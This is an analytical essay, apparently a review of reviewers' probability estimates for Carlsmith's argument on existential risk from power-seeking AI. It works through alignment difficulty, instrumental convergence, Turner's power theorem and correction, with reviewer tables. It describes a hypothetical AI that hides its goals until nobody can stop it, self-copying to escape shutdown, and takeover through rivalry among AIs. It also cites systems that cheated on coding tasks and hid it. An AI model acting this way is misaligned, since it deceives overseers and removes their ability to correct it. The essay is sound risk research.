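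Carlsmith replied that a couch potato does have objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding hassle, and would generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He thought the hard part was building something equally harmless that also greatly outperforms humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes outside their work, so it was not hard to imagine improving a system's scientific ability without making it much more power-seeking. He also said that confusion about what it means to pursue objectives was one of the most likely ways his abstractions might mislead.

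### Why most reviewers accepted Incentives

Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect strong incentives to build such systems. Planning and strategic awareness are useful for many tasks people want done. With the techniques available, building systems that have these abilities may be the most efficient way to do those tasks. The abilities may also develop in any sufficiently sophisticated system, whether or not its makers want them.

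Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both gave the premise 80%, but for different reasons. Aschenbrenner put most weight on usefulness. He thought an oracle, which only answers questions, would probably still need people to work alongside it, while an APS system could replace them. If very rapid economic growth depends on replacing human labor, the incentive to build APS systems would be extremely large.

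Garfinkel thought that a system with enough experience could in principle learn any behavior that a planner can produce, so he did not consider planning inherently more useful. AlphaGo without its search, for example, could reach the same standard by playing far more games. In most fields, however, nobody can supply that much experience, so he expected developers to choose planners because they are much cheaper to train. Carlsmith thought some tasks would require planning in any case, such as landing on a new planet and building a working car from its unfamiliar materials in a limited time.

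Garfinkel also doubted that planning would emerge as a byproduct, since he thought some kinds of network could become very sophisticated without it. But if planning did emerge by itself, he expected strategic awareness to be very hard to prevent in some circumstances. For example, it would be difficult to build a capable autonomous weapon that could not work out that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from switching it off.

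Kokotajlo and Lifland gave Incentives 90%, and Soares gave 100% in his offhand figures for the six-step version. Carlsmith could imagine the premise failing mainly through systems he called "sphexish", after a wasp known for rigidly repeating its routines. Such systems might do valuable work with planning too brittle or too specialized ever to extend to seeking power. Soares agreed that a sphexish way of building nanotechnology would be better than any other known way to save the world, but he did not expect it to be feasible.

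Nanda and the two anonymous reviewers gave 50%, and Levinstein gave 65%. Anonymous 1 thought that demand for machine learning might slow down. Thorstad's 20% is the only answer below one half. His questions about the terms may help explain it, because the more planning and awareness a system needs to count as APS, the more ordinary work people can do without one. His later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists financial and sociopolitical objections to this premise, and technological objections to feasibility by 2070, among the ways to resist Carlsmith's argument. The 20% has almost no effect on his conclusion, since his total would still be below 0.0001% if he had given 80%.

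### The estimates with Timelines granted

Dividing a reviewer's multiplied estimate by their probability for Timelines gives the estimate they would have if APS systems were certain to become feasible by 2070. The last column of the table also sets Incentives to 100%. Soares's row uses his offhand six-step figures, and Wallace's row treats the premise he left blank as 100%.

| Reviewer | Multiplied estimate | Timelines at 100% | Timelines and Incentives at 100% |
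|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 81% | 81% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 57% | 63% |
| Lifland | 30% | 46% | 51% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 15% | 23% |
| Nanda | 9% | 14% | 28% |
| *Carlsmith, for reference* | 5.1% | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 0.00015% |

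Granting Timelines changes Wallace's estimate the most, raising it from 2% to above Levinstein's and Nanda's, because nearly all of his optimism was about dates. Aschenbrenner's estimate quadruples and Garfinkel's more than triples, yet both remain far below Carlsmith's because both reviewers also doubted later premises. Anonymous 2 left Alignment difficulty blank and so has no row. Even if this reviewer meant 0.99% for Timelines, granting the premise would still leave the overall estimate below 0.1%.

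The median of the twelve multiplied estimates rises from about 3% to about 10%, with Anonymous 2's overall figure used in place of a product. Much of that increase comes from Wallace's estimate moving from the lower half to the upper half. Without his estimate, the median would rise from 3.5% to 6.4%.

Among the nine reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six answers, granting Timelines reduces the variance of the logarithms of their totals by a third. This is more than the premise's 19% share because reviewers who doubted the dates also tended to doubt the later premises, and the share includes only half of the effect of this correlation. With Thorstad included, granting Timelines hardly changes the variance, since his very low total has almost nothing to do with dates.

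### Arrival in the 2020s is a different condition

Each reviewer answered the later premises on the assumption that APS systems become feasible at some point before 2070, so the answers average over early and late arrivals. A reviewer who expected a late arrival was mostly imagining a world with decades more research. These recomputed figures therefore don't show what the reviewers would believe if APS systems arrived in the 2020s.

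Suppose a reviewer puts the risk at 10% if the systems arrive before 2040 and 1% if they arrive between then and 2070, and considers the later period four times as likely. Dividing the reviewer's overall probability by their probability for the Timelines premise gives 2.8%, the average risk given arrival by 2070. If the systems arrive in 2028, the right figure is 10%.

At least two reviewers gave signs that their answers would change with the date such systems arrived. Soares said that humanity's odds would be much better if general AI came after 2070. Aschenbrenner expected people to have a lot more experience and better tools by the time dangerous planners appeared, so an early arrival would remove one of his main reasons for optimism. An early arrival would not necessarily raise every reviewer's estimate of the risk, because it would also show which methods had produced the systems, and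 a reviewer might find those methods safer than expected.

A commenter on the 2021 post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low because APS systems might arrive early. The commenter put the chance of such systems by 2035 at 60%, and the risk of catastrophe if they came that soon at about 50%, because there would have been little time for alignment work. Together these figures imply a 30% chance of catastrophe from early arrival. Even with only a 10% chance of arrival by 2035, which the commenter thought Carlsmith would accept, early arrival alone would account for his entire 5%. The argument depends on the 50% figure, which Carlsmith need not accept, but it shows that a single probability for "by 2070" can leave out how much the risk depends on when the systems arrive.

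### The evidence since 2021

AI has since advanced much faster than the lower probabilities on Timelines implied. Aschenbrenner expected language models first and systems that plan much later, but within four years developers had turned language models into agents that take an instruction and carry out a task step by step.

Aschenbrenner's own forecasts had changed even earlier. Kannegieter (2024) recounts in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner published a book-length essay in June 2024 predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027. Kannegieter thought the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny. The essay is about AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, and in 2021 Aschenbrenner had distinguished such AI from APS systems. Even so, it is hard to see how a system could take over that work without making and carrying out long plans, so his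 25% for 2070 is difficult to reconcile with the later forecast.

Kokotajlo, who gave the earliest median date of any reviewer, now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario he and his colleagues published in 2025, describes AI systems that help to build their successors. During 2027, a single copy of the leading system becomes better than any human at AI research. The scenario follows one possible course of events in detail and is not a median forecast. In a later update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder to earlier than late 2029. These forecasts come from people who have long expected rapid progress, so they are weaker evidence on Timelines than the abilities of current systems.

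Current systems meet the agentic planning part of the APS definition more clearly than the other two parts. They choose steps toward a goal, act on them and revise them when something fails. In 2021 Garfinkel wrote that the most relevant evidence on whether planning can emerge would be models that perform dramatically better with more "time to think". Giving models this time is now standard practice, and the 80,000 Hours video describes letting a model think out loud on a scratch pad as one of the main ways to make it smarter. Current systems therefore come close to meeting even Garfinkel's stricter standard.

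Whether a system has advanced capability depends partly on interpretation, because Carlsmith requires superior performance on "some set of tasks" without specifying how many tasks or how broad they must be. A system that beats the best programmers at well-specified problems but cannot run a large engineering project would satisfy a literal reading of the definition but not a stricter one.

People can disagree most about strategic awareness. A language model can explain what an AI system would gain by copying itself to another computer, but the definition requires the system to use such knowledge when it makes plans. The 80,000 Hours video mentions systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, and others that cheated on coding tasks and learned to hide it when people objected. Such behavior suggests a system can take its overseers into account, at least in a narrow setting. It is still far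 from the years of patient deception Aschenbrenner described. There is also no agreed answer to Thorstad's question about how broad the awareness has to be.

A reader who takes Carlsmith's wording literally could therefore put Timelines close to 100% today. Under Aschenbrenner's more demanding idea of planning, the premise is still a forecast. But it has more than forty years to come true before the 2070 deadline, and 10% or 25% now looks much too low.

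The evidence for the Incentives premise has also become stronger. According to the same video, OpenAI and Anthropic released their first public agents in May 2025, and the industry ultimately aims to build a computer system that is itself a worker. Companies are building planners deliberately, because customers will pay for them. Customers have less reason to ask for strategic awareness, but a system that does a person's job needs to know a good deal about people and institutions, so the incentive to build planners will tend to produce that awareness too. Thorstad's 20% is hard to defend unless a system needs much more than this to count as APS.

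## Alignment difficulty: whether safe versions are much harder to build

If companies build APS systems, the risk depends on whether people can keep control of them. The alignment difficulty premise is that practically PS-aligned systems would be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look good enough to deploy.

Alignment could therefore be very hard and the premise still false, for example if safe systems took twenty years of research and tempting but unsafe ones took nineteen. Systems that misbehave openly don't count toward the premise. Carlsmith expected that if house-cleaning robots kept killing people's cats, companies would struggle to make money from them. He was more worried about systems that behave well enough to sell and seek power later.

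Thorstad gave this premise 0.1%, Garfinkel 15% and Wallace 30%. Aschenbrenner kept Carlsmith's 40%. Everyone else who answered gave a higher probability, from Tarsney's 50% up to Soares's 95%, with Kokotajlo and Lifland at 75% and Anonymous 1 at 80%. Soares's 95% is for the three-premise version, which does not assume strong incentives, and his offhand figure for the six-step version was 90%. The median of the eleven answers is 65%, so most of the panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about this premise, even though the panel's median overall estimate is lower than his.

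### Why a flawed system might seek power

Carlsmith's case starts from instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for the book Soares later wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares it to the way motorists with different destinations nearly all need to stop for fuel.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms its faulty objectives lead it to supply only one. This behavior is misaligned and may do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity's future. It would become misaligned power-seeking if the system hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith claimed that if an APS system plans in pursuit of faulty objectives in some situations, we should expect by default that it will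 also seek power in some situations.

He gave two main reasons why the objectives might be faulty. First, trainers often reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, people rated a system on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Second, even a perfect measure of success can produce a system that pursues a different goal. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will go to the wrong place when the arrow is elsewhere.

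Carlsmith thought APS systems would also be harder to make safe than planes or bridges. Their designers may not understand how they reach decisions, and a system may behave well during tests in order to be deployed. A failure could also spread like an escaped virus. Designers could build systems with narrow abilities, give them only short-term goals, or create incentives for them to cooperate, but Carlsmith could not tell how much these measures would help.

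### Garfinkel's door-user and toy car

Garfinkel found this part of the report the least convincing. He agreed that for the vast majority of objectives one could write down, the best way to achieve them would involve harmful grabs for power, but he doubted that this is much evidence about the systems people will actually train.

One of his examples is a system that learns mostly from human feedback. Its trainers don't want it to kill its overseers or walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalize anything even vaguely violent, and the system comes to rate violent plans very low. But the training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building it remains peaceful but occasionally walks through a fire exit, so it is misaligned without showing any sign of seeking power.

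Carlsmith had suggested that a safe system would have to ignore the usefulness of power, which seemed to him delicate to train. Garfinkel answered that a system can see what a murder would achieve and still rate the plan as terrible. Carlsmith found the example useful. He thought a system that lacked a rule, such as staying out of fire exits, might have much less reason to seek power than one with a goal of bringing about some outcome. His report had covered both kinds of fault without separating them.

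Garfinkel also thought Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence made the risk harder to estimate. It requires estimating how likely a system is to be misaligned at all, and then how likely a misaligned system is to seek power. Garfinkel preferred to ask directly how likely the system is to seek power. Carlsmith agreed that this might be better, since trainers could concentrate on removing power-seeking and tolerate other faults.

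Garfinkel described an autonomous toy car that does no planning to show that useful power need not be tempting. At the first step, the car either turns its engine on or leaves it off. If the engine is on, the car chooses one of three speed changes at each of five later steps, so there are 243 possible journeys with the engine on and one with it off. For most goals that depend on the car's path, the car should turn the engine on. But people can easily train it to leave the engine off by consistently giving negative feedback whenever it turns the engine on. With 100 choices at each step instead of three, the number of journeys rises to ten billion, but the training is no harder.

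Unlike the car, real systems should avoid seeking many kinds of power, and trainers can penalize only the kinds they see. A system that has learned to avoid doors with "EXIT" in green paint might walk through one with the word in red. But Garfinkel thought that a system whose trainers had penalized every form of coercion would need an extremely large failure of this kind to try to conquer the world. Successful conquest is also a tiny fraction of possible behavior, so random errors in training would be unlikely to produce it. Only a strong bias toward conquest would make it likely, and he saw no obvious reason to expect one.

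People might also reward bad behavior by mistake, as they did in the grasping experiment. Garfinkel replied that a helpful assistant is very far from a world conqueror. For feedback to turn one into the other, trainers would have to keep rewarding incompetent attempts at conquest and smaller acts of violence or manipulation along the way.

### Good behavior from bad motives

Carlsmith worried much more about trainers rewarding good behavior that comes from bad motives than about them rewarding visibly bad behavior. Suppose a company trains an AI system to do science, and early in training it acquires the goal of learning as much science as possible. As it becomes more capable, it begins to plan and to understand its own situation. It works out that harming people now would get it corrected, and that it could learn far more by waiting until nobody can stop it. From then on it behaves well,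 so its trainers see no clumsy attempts at conquest. They reward it, and its original goal survives the rest of training.

Garfinkel granted that if a system tries out strategies in an internal simulation that people can't read, its plans could become dangerous without any warning in its behavior. He had some sympathy for the idea that planning greatly increases the risk, but said he was fairly confused about how much. The two men also meant different things by planning, which made the point harder to settle.

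Carlsmith called his scenario "a pretty specific kind of story". The system has to acquire a goal that power would serve and find that pretending is useful, and its developers have to miss the deception. He said he would feel a lot better if he knew that this kind of deception would never happen. The toy car case offers little reassurance about it, because more feedback corrects a system that is doing the wrong thing but not one that already gets full marks by pretending.

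Carlsmith also agreed that it might be fairly easy to give systems a strong dislike of seizing power, even if their objectives were faulty in other ways. This was one of his main reasons for optimism, but he saw two difficulties. A system that has learned never to kill might instead do something similar that its training did not cover, such as freezing people cryonically. Trainers also cannot simply penalize everything that resembles power-seeking, because a useful system needs some kinds of power, such as the ability to keep running and learn new information.

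### Human evolution and exploding pants

Carlsmith used human evolution as a precedent for training that goes wrong. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people use birth control. Garfinkel thought this was, if anything, reassuring. If evolution had inevitably given humans a single-minded drive to spread their genes, he would worry that AI training inevitably produces a similar drive and that developers have little freedom to shape systems' goals. Carlsmith did not follow this reasoning, and his view seems stronger. Developers choose what to reward, so they would have more control if training reliably gave systems exactly the rewarded aim.

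Garfinkel's other point about evolution is stronger. Violence often benefited our ancestors. He cited, from memory, high estimates of historical violence that imply about one murder for every four people who left descendants. Our ancestors also suffered for violence, through retaliation or ostracism, and even this mixed feedback left most people unable to contemplate killing an acquaintance with their bare hands to achieve a goal they cherish. Developers would virtually never reward an AI system for murder, and they could regularly reward it for letting someone switch it off. Garfinkel expected this more consistent feedback to produce a stronger and more reliable aversion to violence.

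But human restraint depends on circumstances. Carlsmith pointed out that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. People who could never kill by hand have ordered wars. An aversion to seeking power may not hold once power takes little effort to get.

Garfinkel also questioned Carlsmith's comparison with other technology. Carlsmith expected safe AI to be harder to build than unsafe AI, just as a plane that flies safely is harder to build than one that only flies. Garfinkel argued that some failures are much less natural than crashes. Pouring gunpowder into the pockets would make a pair of pants explode, but no sensible way of making pants produces explosive ones by accident. He thought it was an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a crashing plane or exploding pants.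 Carlsmith replied that many people worry about AI because they think power-seeking is a very natural failure for a planner with objectives. He wrote that "things are really looking up" if they are wrong.

Garfinkel's 15% also depends on how he read the premise. He was unsure how serious power-seeking had to be to count, and assumed some minimum. Someone who counted every slight attempt to gain influence would probably give a higher figure. If Garfinkel had used Carlsmith's 40% instead, his overall estimate would be about 1.1%.

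### Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument

In his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and has since written two papers on why the existing arguments fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims.

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
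- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but very few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The step from the first claim to the second fails if an agent has other goals that hold it back, and the step from the second to the third needs a further argument about degree.

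Thorstad applies the same test to misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that it would accept disempowering people to achieve it. The known training failures are much less severe than this, and many come from very simple systems. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer and less severe as systems train on a wider range of situations.

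Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. In a theorem from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the current situation. V* is the largest total reward the agent can get from there onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the current reward, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

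Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options tend to have more power, and that agents therefore tend to keep their options open. "Tend" here refers to a count of the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can shut down or move to one of three other states, and stays wherever it goes. If it gives each of the four states a different value, there are 24 ways to assign the values, and shutdown gets the highest value in six. The agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters. With 99 other states, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

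Thorstad objects that this count is a poor guide to what an agent will want. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two acts produces an equally valid assignment, but he was never likely to have it, and adding more crimes to his options would not make him more likely to commit one. AI systems also get their values from training, and developers do not pick reward assignments at random.

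He makes the same point with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ways of counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If the small example had twelve such states alongside the three others, the agent would enter Dreamland in 80% of the assignments. If the count predicts behavior, developers can make dangerous agents harmless by adding enough of these states. If a clever agent would instead treat them all as equivalent to being switched off, the count does not predict behavior, and the original result gives little reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

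The earlier of the two papers, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, adds that such models often describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or act on moral reasons. He discusses a 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in which a superintelligent agent does not mind draining resources from any part of the universe it has no preferences about. The model assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a real system would be that indifferent to people.

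Carlsmith has since said that the discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his report. He still finds it reasonable to expect a system with faulty objectives to seek power in some situations. But practical alignment depends on the situations a system actually meets, and he no longer thinks there is a very clean argument that it would seek power in those. He lists difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. He thinks the traditional argument comes closer to working for systems that could take over very easily in many different ways.

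Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is convincing, but it does not justify a probability as low as 0.1%. An argument can fail and its conclusion still be true, so a figure that low needs a separate reason to think alignment will be easy. The premise also requires much less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because it covers power-seeking on any scale, and later premises cover how far the power-seeking goes. Thorstad gave Disempowerment 0.5%, and if he based both figures on the same doubt about catastrophic ambitions, he has counted it twice. Even with 40% on alignment difficulty, his overall estimate would be only about 0.009%.

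### Wallace on understanding what one builds

Wallace gave 30% for a different reason. He suspected that building APS systems is closely linked to understanding their goals, and he doubted that anyone would teach such systems goals through something as crude as training data. Anonymous 1 similarly said that developers might need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they can make those systems much more capable, but still gave the premise 80%.

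So far developers have not needed that kind of understanding. They have turned language models into agents by training them on large amounts of data and rewarding good results, and they still cannot interpret most of what happens inside the models. Wallace could answer that these are not yet the systems he had in mind, since he gave only a 10% chance that anyone would be able to build those by 2070. Commercial pressure may also produce part of what he expected, because customers want systems that follow instructions. But a company can make a system follow instructions in ordinary use without knowing why it does so.

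### Soares on limited time and pressure to deploy

In Soares's view, alignment would fail if it were too hard to finish between the day the first team has a sufficiently capable system and the day somebody deploys one. He did not expect it to be harder than anything people have done before. He thought hoping for alignment to be easy was like a programmer hoping new code will have no bugs.

Carlsmith expected researchers to have more time, including years to work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to be informative. He thought AI tools would give them increasingly useful help. He also expected long delays before anyone gave such systems important jobs, because large organizations adopt new technology slowly. Soares thought a much longer window would require a huge coordination effort across civilization, which he considered people incapable of organizing.

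Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about whether developers could get by with a system with very limited aims. Carlsmith described one whose only goal is to produce, in a single pass, a plan that a second system will rate highly. Soares replied that anyone who can reliably give a powerful system such a narrow goal has already solved the hard part of alignment. He also didn't expect people to build systems that defer to humans in every respect, because he thought this would take a mastery of AI internals that nobody was close to having.

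Soares also objected to the words "superficially attractive to deploy", because he thought people would deploy systems that looked plainly unsafe. In one of his scenarios, developers find that a system is making plans to kill everyone, and they retrain it until the plans no longer appear. Critics warn that this has only hidden the problem from the tests, but the project goes ahead. In another, a team knows its system is unsafe, but a government already has a copy and is using it recklessly, so the team decides that deploying its own is the smaller risk. Soares expected the period to resemble the war in *Catch-22*, where everyone is fumbling, more than the one in *Saving Private Ryan*.

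Carlsmith found the second scenario easy to imagine. In the first, he thought laboratory heads who saw explicit plans to kill everyone would react much more strongly. He added that some kinds of incompetence make people safer, because the public may overreact to small accidents and regulators may hold back a technology that frightens them, as happened with nuclear power. Nanda thought Carlsmith's account of deployment included too much rational weighing of costs and benefits and too little about people's biases. Even Garfinkel was closer to Soares here than on the technical problem. The report's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part.

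Soares's high figure and Garfinkel's low one are therefore partly answers to different questions. Carlsmith's premise compares safe systems with tempting unsafe ones, while Soares compares the work of alignment with the time available. If the first capable team has three months before a rival catches up, a safe version that takes four months is too late, even if it is only slightly harder to build. With thirty years, people may manage something ten times as hard. Carlsmith's wording also excludes systems that nobody finds attractive but somebody deploys anyway, as Lifland also pointed out.

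### Evidence from current systems

Thorstad ran a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumors to speed up the research, a danger the computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

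The answer is evidence against the old fear that a powerful system would take a badly worded instruction literally, but it is much weaker evidence about a system's motivation. Carlsmith expected advanced systems to understand human intentions very well, and he worried about whether they would act on those intentions for their own sake. A system that was only pretending to share human values would have refused too. In his own 2024 paper, Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions, and the test mostly provides evidence about understanding.

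The systems that cheated on coding tasks, and learned to hide it when people objected, come closer to the pattern Carlsmith described. Garfinkel's toy car is easy to train because anyone can see whether its engine is on, but trainers can't always see whether a program passes its tests legitimately. A coding system that sometimes cheats can still be worth using, so it also resembles the flawed but attractive product in the premise.

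Cheating on a task is still very different from seeking power over people. Garfinkel's door-user breaks one rule but follows the more important ones, and a system that fakes a test result but would never attack anyone would fit that example. These cases make 0.1% hard to defend because they show that people can easily build systems with hidden faults. They are much weaker evidence that those faults will include power-seeking, and Garfinkel's 15% already allowed for some chance of that.

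How developers respond to a fault also matters. If a company withholds a model because it fails a safety test, the failure shows that good behavior does not come automatically with greater ability. But the test has also made an unsafe system unattractive to deploy, which is one way the premise can be false. A low estimate of the danger from current models may reflect only their limited abilities, in which case it is weak evidence about APS systems. The most relevant evidence would be how much longer a company needs to build a version that passes, and whether that version still behaves well in situations the tests did not cover.

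Passing a test would be better evidence of safety if developers could also check why the system behaved well. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith divides the available tools into "behavioral science", which studies and shapes what systems do, and "transparency tools", which let people see how they think. He considers behavioral science very powerful, especially once AI systems can do much of the research. Developers can run far more experiments on an AI system than anyone could run on a person. But he also lists difficulties, including that systems may work against the people testing them and that their thinking is opaque. If both are true, good behavior in a test could come from either a safe system or an unsafe one waiting for a chance to misbehave.

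## High-impact failures and disempowerment: whether mistakes get corrected

A company that has deployed a flawed system may still notice the fault and fix it, which Carlsmith calls correction. If a lab sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, correction is easy because the lab can shut the system down. But if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, it may be impossible to find all the copies.

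The high-impact failures premise is true if people correct mistakes too late to prevent enormous damage, and the disempowerment premise is true if the problem then grows until they can no longer act. Carlsmith gave the first a probability of 65% and the second 40%. He expected people to see smaller failures before a very large one, and he thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. But he was pessimistic about international coordination, and he expected the less responsible developers to use risky systems, which would put pressure on the others to do the same.

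### What counts as a failure, and as a loss of power

A trillion dollars is a fairly low threshold for a global disaster. Carlsmith compares it with the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars. Soares said a trillion dollars was no longer such a huge number and was happy to use ten trillion instead.

The premise counts the combined damage from all misaligned systems by 2070, however slowly it accumulates. Read literally, it would be true if such systems stole or destroyed $25 billion a year for forty years. Each incident could be too small to alarm anyone, so a high-impact failure is not always a warning shot. Money that a criminal steals from a bank using an obedient AI system does not count toward the total.

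Disempowerment requires far more than a high-impact failure, although no single AI system has to end up in charge. Carlsmith measures people's influence by the resources they control, so people who live comfortably but control almost nothing could count as disempowered.

People might also end up sharing power with misaligned systems that they cannot remove, or cannot remove without giving up too much. That would fall short of disempowerment, but Carlsmith doubted that it would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power and would keep getting chances to do so while they coexisted with people.

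Garfinkel found it hard to picture how humans would lose control. Different sets of AI systems might each take away a little control, year after year, or a single disaster might end it all at once. He thought the difference probably affected whether people could change course. Carlsmith put most weight on two possibilities. Some group of systems might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or misaligned systems around the world might gain power separately over a short period, perhaps less than five years. He was more hopeful about slower versions, because people would have time to see what was happening and organize against it.

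### Where each reviewer expects things to go wrong

Multiplying a reviewer's probabilities for these two premises gives the chance that humanity loses control if the first three premises are true. The table below shows the probability of each outcome when those first three premises are true. Soares's row uses his offhand figure of 95% for each of the two premises.

| Reviewer | No trillion-dollar failure | Failure, then recovery | Disempowerment |
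|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Lifland | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| Wallace | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Nanda | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| *Carlsmith, for reference* | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Thorstad | 70% | 29.85% | 0.15% |

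Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner are only four percentage points apart in the last column, but they disagree about how likely a trillion-dollar failure is and whether people would recover from one. Aschenbrenner gave a 65% chance of such a failure and a 20% chance that people would then lose control, so he thinks a failure is more likely than not but that people will usually recover. Anonymous 1 gave 10% and 90% for the same two questions, so that reviewer thinks people will probably prevent such a failure but will almost certainly lose control if they don't.

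Someone who agrees with Anonymous 1 should put nearly all their effort into catching small problems early, while someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner has good reason to also spend money on emergency plans and ways to shut systems down. Replacing Anonymous 1's 10% with Carlsmith's 65% would raise that reviewer's overall estimate from 2.3% to about 15%.

According to the summaries published with the reviews, Anonymous 1 was optimistic that warning shots and the reactions to them would prevent high-impact failures. This may explain why the second figure is so high, since a failure that got past those defenses would probably involve a system that people had already failed to control.

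Wallace gave 95% and 75%, which puts him among the most pessimistic reviewers on these two premises, even though his overall estimate is 2%. Kokotajlo's figures rise from 90% to 95%. Thorstad's fall from 30% to 0.5%, and the summaries describe him as especially skeptical of permanent disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, his total would have been 80 times as high, but still about 0.002%. Anonymous 2 is missing from the table because the answers have no exact values, but they also fall, from above 80% for a very large failure to far below 1% for a permanent loss of control.

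### Aschenbrenner's case for correction

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep one another in check. His example is China, which he describes as very misaligned and probably power-seeking, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He is quite worried about China, but he thinks competition generally does a good job of containing such agents. Amazon also has a great deal of power and aims that differ from the public's, but society still manages to direct it more or less toward useful ends.

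Aschenbrenner expected the same to happen with a misaligned AI system, because it would appear in a world that already had many other advanced AI systems. It would probably have to hack into infrastructure or armies to control them, and specialized cyber-defense systems would already be in place to stop it. People could also use one AI system against another. Aligning a system in every respect may be hard, but he did not think it would be very hard to tell one to counter another's disinformation or defend against an enemy's robot army.

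Another reason for his confidence was that AI systems need chips and data centers, which are physical objects that a government can seize or destroy. If a system started to take over, he wrote, the United States could use its navy to stop chip shipments and fire Tomahawk missiles at the data centers.

Finally, he believed people would be willing to act, because he thought society was far too cautious about new technology. During the pandemic, American regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although he thought such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given the country running them a huge advantage. He expected people to treat a misbehaving AI system with the same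 caution.

He still accepted Carlsmith's 65% for High-impact failures, and noted that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI. But he claimed that if a system caused harm on the scale of climate change, people would stop it before it took over the world.

Aschenbrenner saw two ways that correction could fail. One is a sudden jump in capability, often called "foom", which leaves a single system far ahead of everyone else. He wrote that if someone in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like that of 2021, "we are doomed". The other is coordinated deception lasting years, which he thought would require very advanced planning.

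He found the deception scenario somewhat implausible, partly because rival countries would have to put the same or very similar systems in charge of their armed forces. Each system would need to fail in the same way from the start, and any of them might expose the others.

### Rivalry that leaves people behind

Carlsmith answered by comparing humans and chimpanzees. No single person or institution rules the world, and humans constantly compete and fight with one another, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. Rival AI systems could likewise keep one another in check while people lost all influence over the result.

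His other example is a world run by many powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize the clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so none of them can take over, but humans and the institutions that serve them can't compete with any of them. The future is then directed toward maximizing clicks, and this outcome doesn't require a sudden jump in capability.

Aschenbrenner's argument works only if people stay competitive with misaligned APS systems. They could build aligned systems that are just as capable. If they can't, they must rely on other advantages, such as cybersecurity, control of chips and the weapons they already have. Carlsmith saw these as a temporary fix at best, since the misaligned systems would keep improving. He suspected that the disagreement was mostly about how much such advantages would achieve.

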